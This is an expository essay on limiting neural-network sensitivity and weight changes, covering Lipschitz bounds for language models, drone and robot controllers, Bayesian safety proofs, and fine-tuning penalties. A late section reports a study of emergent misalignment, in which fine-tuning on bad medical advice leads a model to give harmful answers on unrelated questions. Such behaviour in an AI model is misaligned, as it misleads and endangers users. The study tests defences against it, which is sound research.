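The limit hurt performance much less on an easier task, predicting the next character in Shakespeare's works. A model with two million weights and a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy and a loss of 1.29. A larger published model without a bound had a loss of 1.47, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that it may not have been tuned carefully. Their own model needed an unusual setting that made later layers train more than earlier ones, and they do not know why. Their lowest loss, 1.20, came with a bound of about 6.

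Small image classifiers also performed well under a limit. Two networks trained on CIFAR-10 reached about 45% accuracy, although one had a sensitivity bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. When Newhouse and colleagues attacked 2,000 test images, the network with the lower bound lost accuracy more slowly as the attacks grew stronger. Scaling down the scores alone could not have produced this difference. But the networks also used different optimisers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the limit. Both networks were far less accurate than the best certified classifiers, which reach 85% or more on the same images.

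### What a bound of 10²⁶⁴ proves

The bound grows so quickly because activations can grow from block to block. With a cap of 1, no activation vector has a root mean square above 1, and the blocks do not amplify changes. Most of the bound of 10 comes from the last step, which multiplies the model's scores by 8.

With a cap of 16, one feed-forward block can multiply the size of its input by 16 × 16 / 1.1289, or about 227. Averaging the result with the unchanged input reduces this factor to about 10, so ten such blocks can turn a vector of size 1 into one of size 10¹⁰. The bound for attention depends on the size of the values times the larger of the query and key sizes. For an input of size r, this product can be up to (16r)² = 256r², or about 10²² when r = 10¹⁰. The final bound is the product of such factors over all the layers.

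This bound is too loose to certify the model's prediction on any text other than the original. If the most likely token scores 2 points higher than the runner-up, the bound guarantees that the prediction will stay the same only if the embeddings change by less than about 10⁻²⁶⁴. Even double-precision arithmetic cannot represent a change smaller than about 10⁻¹⁶ to a number near 1.

The bound also doesn't show that the model is extremely sensitive. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest activation was 160, about a thousandth of the baseline's. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case and that their bounds may be loose. A tighter calculation would have to lower the bound enormously to be useful, since even a reduction by a factor of 10²⁰ would leave it at 10²⁴⁴.

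Small activations do not prove low sensitivity either. Sensitivity is how much the numbers inside the model change between similar inputs, while activation size shows only how large those numbers became on one batch of ordinary text. An attacker may also find a text that produces much larger activations. The model with a cap of 8 and a soft cap had a smaller bound on sensitivity but a larger maximum activation than the model with a cap of 16, so the two measures rank these models differently.

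### Limits that help large models train

Developers of much larger models limit weights for practical reasons. High attention scores can make the training loss jump suddenly and sometimes make training fail. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a remedy for a language model with 1.04 trillion weights, of which about 32 billion are active for each token. In an earlier test of a 53-billion-weight model trained with the Muon optimizer, the highest attention score soon passed 1,000.

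Weight decay alone may allow large attention scores. The Kimi Team multiplies Muon's updates by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's larger dimension. For a dimension of 7,168, this gives each update a spectral norm of about 17 before the learning rate is applied, so a weight decay of 0.1 would allow the weight matrix's spectral norm to reach about 170.

Their remedy, QK-Clip, checks the highest score S in each attention head, one of several copies of attention that run in parallel. If S exceeds a threshold τ, it multiplies that head's query and key weights by √(τ/S). With S = 400 and τ = 100, it halves both sets of weights, which reduces the score to 100. K2's version of attention requires dividing the reduction between the weights slightly differently, because all the heads in a layer share one part of their keys.

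Kimi Team set QK-Clip's threshold at 100 and trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a jump in the loss. The highest scores stayed at the threshold early on and settled below it after about 30% of training. In smaller tests, clipping did not reduce performance. QK-Clip acts only on scores that have already occurred on the training text. It does not cap the norm of the weights or the score a new text could produce, so a clipped model has no Lipschitz certificate.

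Other results on QK-Clip are mixed. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) finds it unstable at high learning rates and instead adjusts the learning rates of the query and key weights. *DriveZero* (2026) uses it in the image-processing part of a driving system, with a threshold of 1,000. QK-Clip prevented jumps in the loss there, and the network's outputs changed less after a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

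A more radical design fixes the norms throughout the model. *nGPT* (2024) scales the vectors that make up the weight matrices and the vectors passing between blocks to length 1. It reports reaching the same accuracy in a twentieth to a quarter of the training steps. *Training nGPT* (2026) extends the method to newer designs that combine attention with other ways of processing a sequence. But fixing the length of each row of a matrix does not fix the matrix's spectral norm. If 1,000 rows of length 1 all point the same way, the spectral norm is √1,000, or about 32. Scaling the vectors between blocks to length 1 also brings back the problem that layer normalisation has with inputs near zero.

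*Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) holds the spectral norm constant during training. Each step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest while keeping the norm approximately constant, then rescales them to correct the remaining error. A model with 1.7 billion weights, trained this way on 100 billion tokens, reached AdamW's final loss in 19% fewer steps than AdamW, while Muon took 12% fewer. It averaged 56.4% on eight accuracy tests, compared with 54.8% for AdamW and 55.3% for Muon.

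However, each step of the new method took 11% longer than Muon's. Muon reached AdamW's final loss in about 10% less computing time than AdamW, and the new method in about 8% less. A simpler variant, which rescales the weights without searching for the best direction, scored 56.2% and took only 1% longer per step than Muon. The model still normalises its activations, so fixing the norms of its matrices does not give it a finite Lipschitz bound.

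Researchers disagree about whether such strict control is necessary. *Curvature-Conditioned Multiscale Momentum with Sphere Constraints for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that every fixed-norm method it tested beat Muon with weight decay. Fixing the norm lowered the loss by only about 0.01, and a further change to the optimiser lowered it by another 0.02. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) argues that, for moderately large models, controlling the size of the updates is enough and that normalising the weights as well wastes computation.

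*Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) attributes the growth of spectral norms in Muon without weight decay mainly to the rows getting longer, so its method controls only row length. This keeps the spectral norms from drifting upward and makes the choice of weight decay less important.

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon also matched or outperformed AdamW on larger models, with 30 billion and 72 billion weights in total. Developers of such models could therefore use Muon and weight decay to cap the norm of each matrix with little loss in performance. But capping each matrix still falls far short of a useful bound on the whole model, as the jump from 10 to 10²⁶⁴ shows.

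### Distance between texts and difference in meaning

It is unclear what a useful bound would guarantee for text. A language model's Lipschitz constant is based on distances between embeddings, which are not differences in meaning. Changing "This mushroom is now edible" to "This mushroom is not edible" replaces one token, but it should reverse the answer to whether someone can eat the mushroom. Putting "please" in front of a question leaves its meaning alone but moves every later token one place along, so each position holds a different token. The measure that Newhouse and colleagues use counts only the largest change at any position, so the harmless edit can be as large as the important one.

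Even for the model with a bound of 10, the bound does not guarantee that a prediction stays the same when a single word is replaced. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, a gap of about 2.2 between their scores. The bound limits the root mean square of the changes to all the scores, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the whole change could fall on these two. The prediction is then guaranteed to hold only for embedding changes below about 0.0007. If embeddings have a root mean square of 1, replacing a token with an unrelated one typically changes the embedding by about 1.4.

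A much lower bound would not solve the problem. If a certificate covered every replacement of one word in the sentence about the mushroom, it would also cover replacing "now" with "not", and the model would have to give the same answer to both versions. An image classifier can use a radius too small for the correct answer to change, but the smallest possible edit to text is a change of token, and that can change the correct answer.

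A stable answer can also be harmful. If a model gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent, low sensitivity means it will give much the same instructions when the request changes slightly. Low sensitivity could also protect a refusal against small changes to the request, but an attacker can rewrite the whole request.

A Lipschitz bound limits changes in a model's scores, but a small change in the scores can still lead to a very different answer when the model writes more than one token, because the model adds each token it chooses to the text before predicting the next. Suppose a model is asked whether a mushroom is safe to eat, and it gives "yes" a probability of 50.1% and "no" 49.9%. A tiny change in the input can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer may then explain why the mushroom is poisonous instead of why it is safe.

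## Controllers whose weights are limited to keep a machine stable

A feedback controller measures the state of a machine, such as a drone's height, compares it with the target and sends a command to the motors. The command changes the state, and the cycle repeats many times a second. The controller's mistakes therefore affect its later inputs, as a language model's do when it reads its own text. If a learned part of the controller reacts too strongly to a small error, its correction overshoots and causes a larger error, to which it again reacts too strongly.

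A loop with a single number shows when this happens. Let e be the current error, L the Lipschitz constant of the learned part, and g the gain, which is the factor by which the machine turns a change in the command into a change in the next error. In the worst case,

next error = g · L · e

The loop is certain to settle if g · L is below 1, which means L below 2 when g = 0.5. With L = 1.5, each error is 75% of the last, and about 6% of the original error remains after ten steps. With L = 2.5, each error is 125% of the last, and after ten steps the error is more than nine times its original size. The machine determines the limit on L here, whereas for an image classifier a limit on L means little without the margin.

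With L = 0, the error in this loop disappears after one step, because the formula assumes that the machine settles when the network does nothing. Some machines don't. Suppose a deviation x grows by 10% per step on its own, and a controller with a single weight w pushes against it:

next x = (1.1 − w) · x

The deviation never grows if w is between 0.1 and 2.1. With w = 3, it changes sides and nearly doubles at every step. With w = 0, it grows by 10% at every step. An upper limit on w prevents the overreaction at w = 3 but not the growth at w = 0, and a limit below 0.1 rules out every controller that works.

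### A drone that learns the air forces near the ground

Close to the ground, the air that a drone's rotors push down increases their lift, which makes a precise landing difficult. In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict this disturbing force from the drone's height, velocity, tilt and motor commands. The data came from about six minutes of flight by an expert pilot. An ordinary controller calculates the force the drone needs to follow its path, and the learned part subtracts the force it predicts the air will exert.

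This creates a circular problem, because the right motor command depends on the predicted force and the predicted force depends on the motor command. The controller gets round this by using the previous command for the prediction. Let B be the matrix that converts motor commands into thrust and turning forces. If the drone's state stays fixed, the commands approach the right one as long as

‖B⁻¹‖ · L < 1

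This is the loop above with ‖B⁻¹‖ as the gain. Shi and colleagues use spectral normalisation during training to keep L below a chosen value.

Another condition concerns the flight itself. Let s be a tracking error that combines position and velocity, k the strength of the ordinary controller's correction, and ε the largest error in the predicted force. Shi and colleagues assume that the command changes by at most ρ · ‖s‖ from one step to the next, since the motors and the tilt control respond much faster than the position control. If k is greater than L · ρ, the tracking error settles at no more than

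ε / (k − L · ρ)

Suppose k = 4, ρ = 0.1 and the disturbing force reaches 2. Without the network, L is 0 and ε is 2, so the limit on the error is 0.5. A network with L = 10 that predicts the force to within 0.3 reduces the limit to 0.1. An equally accurate network with L = 39 raises it to 3, six times the limit without a network.

The formula therefore depends on accuracy as well as low sensitivity, but a limit on the weights guarantees only low sensitivity. Shi and colleagues assume that ε has an upper limit because networks often do well on data similar to their training data. If the drone lands on an unfamiliar surface, ε may be much larger.

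Test flights compared the controller with a version that was identical except that the predicted force was set to zero. The network reduced the height error at landing from 0.13 metres to 0 and the sideways drift by up to 90%. On a path that passed low over the edge of a table, it reduced the height error from 0.153 to 0.027 metres. A network trained without spectral normalisation could produce unexpected commands that led to a crash. The experiments do not compare different values of the limit, so they do not show how much accuracy would be lost with a stricter one.

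Setting the network to zero therefore leaves a controller that can still fly the drone, but the cushion of air keeps the drone from settling on the ground. This controller would fail a criterion that requires a landing height within 5 centimetres of the target, even though the failure is one of performance rather than safety.

Shi and colleagues also tried a model that always predicts the same force. Like the network that always accelerates, it has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but it did worse, causing large errors during take-off.

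### What a stricter limit costs a drone

*Neural-ESO* (Zhang, Suganda and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the limit directly. The drone in the study has an observer, a conventional algorithm that estimates the disturbing force from the difference between expected and measured motion. The network makes a quick first prediction of that force, and the observer corrects the remaining error. The table gives the average height error after landing, in centimetres, with no network and with four limits on L.

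| Limit on L | Ground as in training | Beside an unfamiliar slope |
|---|---|---|
| No network | 1.84 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 2.73 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.53 |
| 2.0 | 1.43 | 2.59 |

Zhang and colleagues explain that a network with a limit of 0.2 cannot fit the data well, while one with a limit of 2.0 reacts too much to noise. The best limit also depends on the surroundings. Each entry is the average of only five landings, and the standard deviations reach 2.5 centimetres, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The data do not establish that the strictest limit is worse than having no network.

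Their stability proof treats tracking the path and estimating the force as two processes that disturb each other in proportion to L. If each process damps errors faster than the other creates them, the errors end up within a fixed range. A lower L makes this condition easier to meet without a very forceful controller or observer.

However, the proof does not account for the network's accuracy. It adds the fastest possible change in the prediction to the fastest possible change in the real force, as if the two always moved in opposite directions. For a given controller and observer, the guaranteed range is therefore narrowest when L = 0, so anyone choosing the limit from the theorem alone would leave the network out. But if a performance floor requires the average error to be below 1 centimetre on familiar ground, only the limits of 0.5 and 1.0 pass, and if the same floor also applies beside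 the slope, only 0.5 does.

In a harder test, the drone flew fast figures of eight near the ground. Its typical height error was 1.91 centimetres with the observer alone and 4.09 with the network added, about the same as with neither. Zhang and colleagues then retrained the network on 30 seconds of data from these flights, which reduced the error to 0.89 centimetres. The observer kept the drone flying during data collection. A rival design that replaces the observer with a neural network could not complete the course.

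### Machines that fail when nothing acts

For other machines, doing nothing is dangerous. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) uses three simulated tasks of this kind. The last column follows from the rules of each task.

| Task | Starting states | Unsafe states | If the controller does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance an inverted pendulum | Within 30 degrees of upright, turning slowly | About 52 degrees or more from upright, or turning too fast | Any tilt grows until the pendulum falls |
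| Steady an unstable system of two numbers | Both between −0.6 and 0.6 | Either at least 1.2 from zero | From (0.6, 0.6), it becomes unsafe after four steps |
| Avoid an approaching intruder | Intruder five steps away, both heights between −2 and 2 | Within one unit of the intruder's height when it arrives | It collides from 13 of the 25 pairs of starting heights |

A controller that outputs zero fails the safety requirement in all three cases, so the criterion rejects it without a performance floor. Other trivial controllers come much closer to passing. In the collision task, a network with all its weights at zero and an output bias that always selects "up" moves five units before the intruder arrives. It ignores the intruder, yet it collides from only one of the 25 pairs of starting heights. It would therefore pass a test with a 95% success threshold, but it could not be proved safe for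 every starting state.

A vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles is a different case because, if it can stand still, it can stay safe by doing nothing. Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, train networks for this task. They divide the vehicle's positions into cells and the control rules into groups, then calculate where each group could take the vehicle from each cell. During training, they adjust the weights so that the network only uses groups that cannot lead to an obstacle.

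Adjusting the weights in this way guarantees that the vehicle avoids obstacles, but Sun and Shoukry point out that it cannot ensure the vehicle reaches its goal. Reaching the goal depends on the training and the data and needs a separate check. Because they set a deadline for this, arriving on time also counts as a safety property under Alpern and Schneider's definition, but it is still harder to guarantee than avoiding obstacles.

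### Controllers that draw their weights at random

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed number. Drawing a value for every weight gives an ordinary network, and how much networks drawn this way disagree indicates how uncertain the model is. The weights usually have normal distributions, which have no upper or lower limit, so there is nearly always a small chance of drawing a dangerous network. Lechner and colleagues note that a 99.9% guarantee of safety would not be enough for millions of autonomous vehicles.

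Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe the problem as a set of weights. For a set T of inputs and a set S of safe outputs, the largest safe weight set is

H = all weights w for which the output f(x) is in S for every x in T

If a network's weights are drawn at random, the probability that the network is safe is the probability that its weights fall in H, the set of safe weights. Suppose that f(x) = wx, inputs lie between −1 and 1, and outputs between −2 and 2 are safe. H then contains every w from −2 to 2. If w is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the network is safe with a probability of about 97.7%.

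For a real network, H is too complicated to compute, so Wicker and colleagues draw sample weights, build a box around each sample and check whether every network in the box is safe. They check a box by passing the ranges of possible inputs and weights through the network layer by layer, which gives a range that must contain the output. The total probability of the safe boxes, which must not overlap, is a lower bound on the probability of safety. In the small example, finding only the box from 0 to 1.8 would prove that the probability of safety is at least 92.2%.

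The weight w = 0 is also in H, so a high probability of safety does not show that the network has learned its task.

These checks cover a single output for each input. A controller acts repeatedly, and a series of outputs that each seem harmless can still bring a pendulum down. Lechner and colleagues prove safety for all time. They start from a box that allows each weight to differ from its mean μ by at most ε:

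μ − ε ≤ w ≤ μ + ε

They then look for an invariant, a set of states of the machine with three properties:

- It contains every starting state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- From any state in the set, one step with any weights from the box leads to another state in the set.

If such a set exists and the controller rejects any weights drawn from outside the box, the machine can never reach an unsafe state, even if the controller draws new weights at every step.

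In the single-weight controller from the start, suppose w has a mean of 0.5 and ε is 0.4, so w is always between 0.1 and 0.9. Each step then multiplies the deviation by a factor between 0.2 and 1, so a deviation that starts between −1 and 1 never leaves that range. With w = 0 the deviation could grow. The box excludes that value, but a cap of 0.9 on the size of w would allow it. Limiting the distance from a controller that already works can therefore rule out inaction, which a limit on size alone never does.

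To find an invariant, Lechner and colleagues train a second neural network to mark states as inside or outside it. A solver then searches for a counterexample, which is a state and a choice of weights that break one of the three rules. If it finds one, the second network trains on it and the search starts again. The proof is complete when the solver shows that no counterexample exists. If time runs out first, the box may still be safe.

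The table shows the largest boxes proven safe, with ε in multiples of the weights' standard deviation, σ. The search took 40 seconds to 15 minutes. Each controller had two versions, one in which only the output layer was random and one in which all the weights were.

| Task | Random output layer | All weights random |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable system of two numbers | 2σ | 0.5σ |
| Inverted pendulum | 2σ | 1.5σ |
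| Collision avoidance | 2σ | 1.5σ |

Rejecting draws can change the network considerably. The fully random pendulum controller has 65 weights and biases. About 87% of the draws for a single weight fall within 1.5σ of the mean, but if the draws are independent, only about one in 11,000 draws of the whole network has all 65 within that range. The developer can avoid most of this waste by redrawing only the weights that fall outside, but rejection still reduces the standard deviation of each weight to about 74% of its original value, or to 28% if the box extends only 0.5σ from the mean. This spread expresses the model's uncertainty, which is a main reason for using a Bayesian network. The experiments measure the size of the box and the computing time, but not how rejection affects performance.

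The controllers are also very small, with 16 hidden neurons, and the simulated machines follow piecewise linear rules that suit the solver. Lechner and colleagues expect difficulties with larger networks, because the underlying verification problem is hard. Checks of single outputs can handle much larger networks, but they do not prove that a machine stays safe over time. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) verifies properties of a collision-avoidance network with about 5,000 parameters in under a second and obtains useful certificates for a traffic-sign classifier with 471,000.

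### Robots that walk under a limit

Many recent robot controllers learn by trial and error in simulation, where motors respond instantly. Such a controller may learn to change its commands abruptly, which makes a real robot vibrate. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) warns that, with noisy sensors, this vibration can break the robot or its surroundings in the worst case.

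*Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tests Lipschitz limits on the neural network that controls a 1.8-metre, 100-kilogram humanoid robot. The network sends torque commands to 12 leg joints 250 times a second. In simulation, a controller without a limit followed speed commands about as well as controllers with one, but the real robot vibrated and failed to walk when using it. A limit of 0.2 stopped the vibration, but a controller with a limit of 0.1 failed to learn.

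The table compares three remedies on the real robot: this limit, a penalty on abrupt motion, and a penalty on how steeply the controller's output changes with its input. The score is the sum of the squared errors in forward and turning speed, so lower is better. The standing-still column gives the score of a robot that ignores the command and does not move.

| Command | Standing still | Penalty on abrupt motion | Penalty on steepness | Limit of 0.2 |
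|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward at 0.25 m/s | 0.0625 | 0.0181 | 0.0155 | 0.0315 |
| Turn at 0.4 rad/s | 0.1600 | 0.0120 | 0.0062 | 0.0154 |
| Forward at 0.1 m/s and turn at 0.2 rad/s | 0.0500 | 0.0229 | 0.0373 | 0.0550 |

In all three tests, the limit produced gentler joint movements and lower energy use than either penalty but had the largest tracking error, a trade-off that Shin and colleagues acknowledge. Training with the limit needed about 12 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 19 for the penalty on steepness.

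With the combined command, the controller scored slightly worse than a robot standing still would have. It may still have followed the command, because a walking robot sways and the score counts swaying as error. But a robot that never takes a step would pass this test if the minimum score were 0.06. Each test lasted only five seconds, so small differences may not be reliable.

Limiting a network's sensitivity does not guarantee that the robot will stay upright. A network that always sends the same torques would meet any limit, but the robot would soon fall over. Shin and colleagues also report that measurements in simulation did not always predict whether a controller would vibrate on the real robot, so they still had to test it there.

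Some of the loss in usefulness may come from using the same limit everywhere. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) argues that no single value suits every region of the input, so a global limit can keep a controller from reaching the best solution. For example, a robot may need to react gently while it stands and sharply when it trips. But *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* considers it infeasible to set a separate limit for every region. It instead adds a term to the training objective that penalizes local sensitivity, which does not guarantee any particular limit. The limit can also vary by direction, though *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier humanoid controllers typically used the same limit in every direction.

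A controller can have low sensitivity and still perform well. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a network that adjusts a flight controller to different conditions. As the rank of these adjustments, a measure of their flexibility, rose from 8 to 64, the product bound fell from 28.38 to 3.73 and the aircraft followed its target more closely. But nobody imposed these bounds. The more flexible adjustments may have both improved the tracking and lowered the bound, so the result does not show that a limit would have helped.

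## Limiting how far fine-tuning may move a model's weights

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to turn a general assistant into one that answers questions about tax law. If the original model has passed its safety tests, its developer would rather not repeat them all for every new version, and hopes that a model whose weights stay close to the original's will also keep its good behaviour. Lechner and colleagues proved safety for every weight setting in a box around the weights of a small working controller. Developers who fine-tune a language model can measure how far its weights have moved, but they usually have no proof that every model within that distance is safe.

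### Springs on the weights

The simplest way to keep the weights close is to add the squared distance to the training loss:

loss = L_new(w) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ (wᵢ − rᵢ)²

Here L_new is the error on the new task, w the current weights, r the reference weights and λ the strength of the penalty. The penalty works like a set of identical springs, each pulling one weight back toward its reference value. It doesn't cap the distance between w and r, because the weights can move any distance that reduces the new error by enough to outweigh the penalty. Applying a criterion that limits this distance therefore requires measuring it after training.

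Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed springs of different stiffness. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, multiplies each term by the importance Fᵢ of that weight for the old task:

loss = L_new(w) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (wᵢ − rᵢ)²

The importance of weight i comes from the Fisher information matrix. Near a minimum of the old task's error, the matrix equals the error's second derivative, which measures how sharply the error rises when weight i moves. Computing the matrix takes only first derivatives, so it is practical for large networks. Many weight settings of a large network perform equally well, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect that one that also does the new task probably lies close to the old one.

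A model with two weights illustrates why the stiffness matters. The model is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both reference weights are 1. On the old task, the input is (10, 0.1) and the model correctly outputs 10.1. Raising w₁ by 0.5 changes this output by 5, while raising w₂ by 0.5 changes it by only 0.05, although both changes move the model the same distance from the reference weights. If the loss is half the squared error, the importance of each weight is the square of its input, which is 100 for w₁ and 0.01 for w₂.

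The new task has the input (1, 1) and requires an output of 4, but the reference model gives 2. The smallest weight change that solves it raises both weights by 1, a distance of 1.41, and doubles the old output. Raising only w₂, by 2, also solves the new task and changes the old output by 0.2, but the distance is 2. A distance cap of 1.5 would therefore accept the destructive update and reject the nearly harmless one. The table shows where training ends up with each penalty.

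| Penalty | λ | New output (target 4) | Change in old output | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for both weights | 1 | 3.33 | 6.73 | 0.94 |
| Equal for both weights | 100 | 2.04 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Weighted by importance | 1 | 3.98 | 0.20 | 1.98 |
| Weighted by importance | 100 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

A penalty of 100 applied equally to all weights protects the old output as well as a weighted penalty of 1 does, but the model learns almost none of the new task.

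Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in a network that learned several versions of MNIST one after another, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Without a penalty for changing its weights, the network forgot the first version while learning the second. Penalizing changes to every weight equally greatly reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second version properly. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned the second version without forgetting the first. The method also helped agents trained on ten Atari games in turn. An agent could score at most one point per game, for playing at human level. Without the penalty, the total score stayed below 1, while agents trained with it learned to play several games.

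The importance values depend on the old examples used to compute them. If those examples include no requests for help with poisoning somebody, the weights that matter only for refusing such requests get an importance of about zero, and fine-tuning can change them with almost no penalty.

The formula also penalizes each weight's change separately. Suppose that 1,000 weights each move just enough to change an output by 0.01, all in the same direction. The output changes by 10, which adds 50 to a loss of half the squared error. With λ = 1, the elastic weight consolidation penalty is only 0.05, because it sums 1,000 separate penalties and leaves out the combined effect of the changes.

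### One weight among seven billion

In real language models, individual weights can differ even more in their effect than in the model with two weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set individual weights to zero in Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights. Perplexity in the table expresses the model's uncertainty about the next token as the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty.

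| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| One particular weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |

Some of the 7,000 weights were larger than the single one, so removing them moved the model further, but it did far less damage. Yu and colleagues call the single weight a super weight. It is in the last matrix of an early feed-forward block, where it produces one enormous activation that the residual connections carry through the rest of the network. After the words "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the activation without restoring the weight recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must have other effects too.

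Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to set exactly this weight to zero, and the experiment doesn't show what fine-tuning will do. But any cap on distance loose enough to allow this change also allows a ruined model. The direction of the change also matters, since moderately enlarging super weights slightly improved accuracy.

A developer can't solve the problem by protecting the largest weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that super weights are critical in two OLMo models, but finds that size alone does not identify them and that the effect does not occur in all modern language models.

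Rescaling causes the opposite error, a long move that changes no output. For distance to limit behaviour, a developer also needs a bound on how sensitive the output is to the weights:

‖f_w(x) − f_r(x)‖ ≤ S · ‖w − r‖

where S is the fastest rate at which the output for x can change as the weights move from r to w. In the model with two weights, S is √(10² + 0.1²), or about 10, for the old input. Keeping that output within 1 of its old value therefore requires a cap of about 0.1 on the distance. The cap is valid, but it makes the new task impossible, since even the shortest solution is 1.41 away. Separate limits of 0.01 on w₁ and 2 on w₂ would keep the old output within 0.3 and leave room for the new task. For a network with billions of weights, finding and proving limits of this kind is much harder.

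### Penalties on changed outputs

Another approach is to penalise changes in what the model outputs, wherever its weights have gone. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the fine-tuned model gives token t the probability p(t) and the reference model gives it q(t), then

loss = L_new(w) + λ · Σₜ p(t) · log(p(t)/q(t))

where the second term is averaged over positions in the training text. If the reference model answers "yes" with a probability of 90% and "no" with 10%, moving to 50% each costs 0.51 before multiplying by λ, while moving to 89% and 11% costs about 0.0005. Rescaling costs nothing.

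A small divergence also gives a guarantee without any bound on S. If D is the divergence between the two models' complete answers to a prompt, the probability of any type of answer to that prompt differs between the two models by at most √(D/2). With D = 0.02, harmful answers can become at most 10 percentage points more likely. The guarantee covers only prompts for which D has been measured.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this penalty against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow field, such as subtly bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects as well. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion weights, on 5,400 such examples. Another language model then judged its answers to general and medical questions,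 and the table gives the share judged harmful.

| Strength of KL penalty | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Reference model, not fine-tuned | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Kaczér and colleagues treat the last column as a measure of learning because they want a defence that stops the spread to other subjects without interfering with the narrow task. By that measure, the model learned almost nothing under the strongest penalty. That is welcome here, since the task was to give bad advice, but the same penalty would also restrict useful changes.

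They therefore also tried harmless tasks. In one, the model had to do arithmetic with the symbols redefined, so that + meant multiply and × meant add. In another, it had to answer questions in Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers. A smaller model learned to solve school maths problems by trial and error instead of by copying examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Reference model | No penalty | KL penalty of 0.1 |
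|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic | 40.8 | 37.0 | 48.2 |
| + and × swapped | 0.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| − and ÷ swapped as well | 1.0 | 34.3 | 1.0 |
| All four symbols reassigned in a cycle | 0.0 | 37.7 | 0.0 |
| Questions in Faroese | 0.0 | 41.6 | 44.6 |
| School maths | 66.3 | 90.7 | 87.7 |

With the penalty, the model learned none of the redefined arithmetic and scored exactly as it had before training. On school maths, raising the penalty to 0.3 reduced accuracy to 78.3%, and raising it to 1.0 reduced accuracy to 61.3%, below the 66.3% the model scored before training. That 5-point gap may be due to chance, since the test had only 100 problems.

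Part of the explanation is that the penalty measures change only on the fine-tuning examples. In the model with two weights, it would penalize moving the new output from 2 to 4, which is the purpose of the training, but would not penalize changing the old output. The formula therefore doesn't ensure that the model still behaves well on general questions. The model did so in this experiment, but might not with another dataset.

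The Faroese result complicates this explanation, because the reference model scored zero on that task too, yet the penalty did no harm. Kaczér and colleagues do not establish how much the penalty reduces performance on realistic tasks, and most of these scores come from a single training run.

A penalty on the squared distance between the two models' internal activations left learning almost unaffected, but it did not prevent emergent misalignment. After the medical training, between 20% and 22% of answers to general questions were harmful at every penalty strength tested from 0.01 to 1, about the same as with no penalty. These strengths may have been too low to have an effect.

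Changing the training data gave the best overall results. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% of ordinary, harmless examples, choosing those that models misaligned on purpose predicted much less accurately than the original model did. Across four harmful datasets, this reduced harmful answers to general questions to between 0.3% and 1.5%. It also allowed the model to learn the redefined arithmetic. But 11% to 15% of its general answers were incoherent, compared with at most 2.3% under the KL penalty. A developer can therefore avoid much of the danger without limiting the size of any change, though the quality of the answers falls somewhat.

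The unchanged reference model meets any limit on distance or divergence and is as safe as before. It can therefore be excluded only by requiring a minimum score on the new task that is higher than its own. On the school maths test, the model trained under the strongest penalty learned nothing but would still have passed a minimum of 60%.

### Unlearning, where distance counts as success

Developers sometimes want to remove information from a model, such as private data or dangerous knowledge. Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a finished model. The surest method is to retrain from scratch without those examples, but this is too expensive for large models, so most methods adjust the existing weights.

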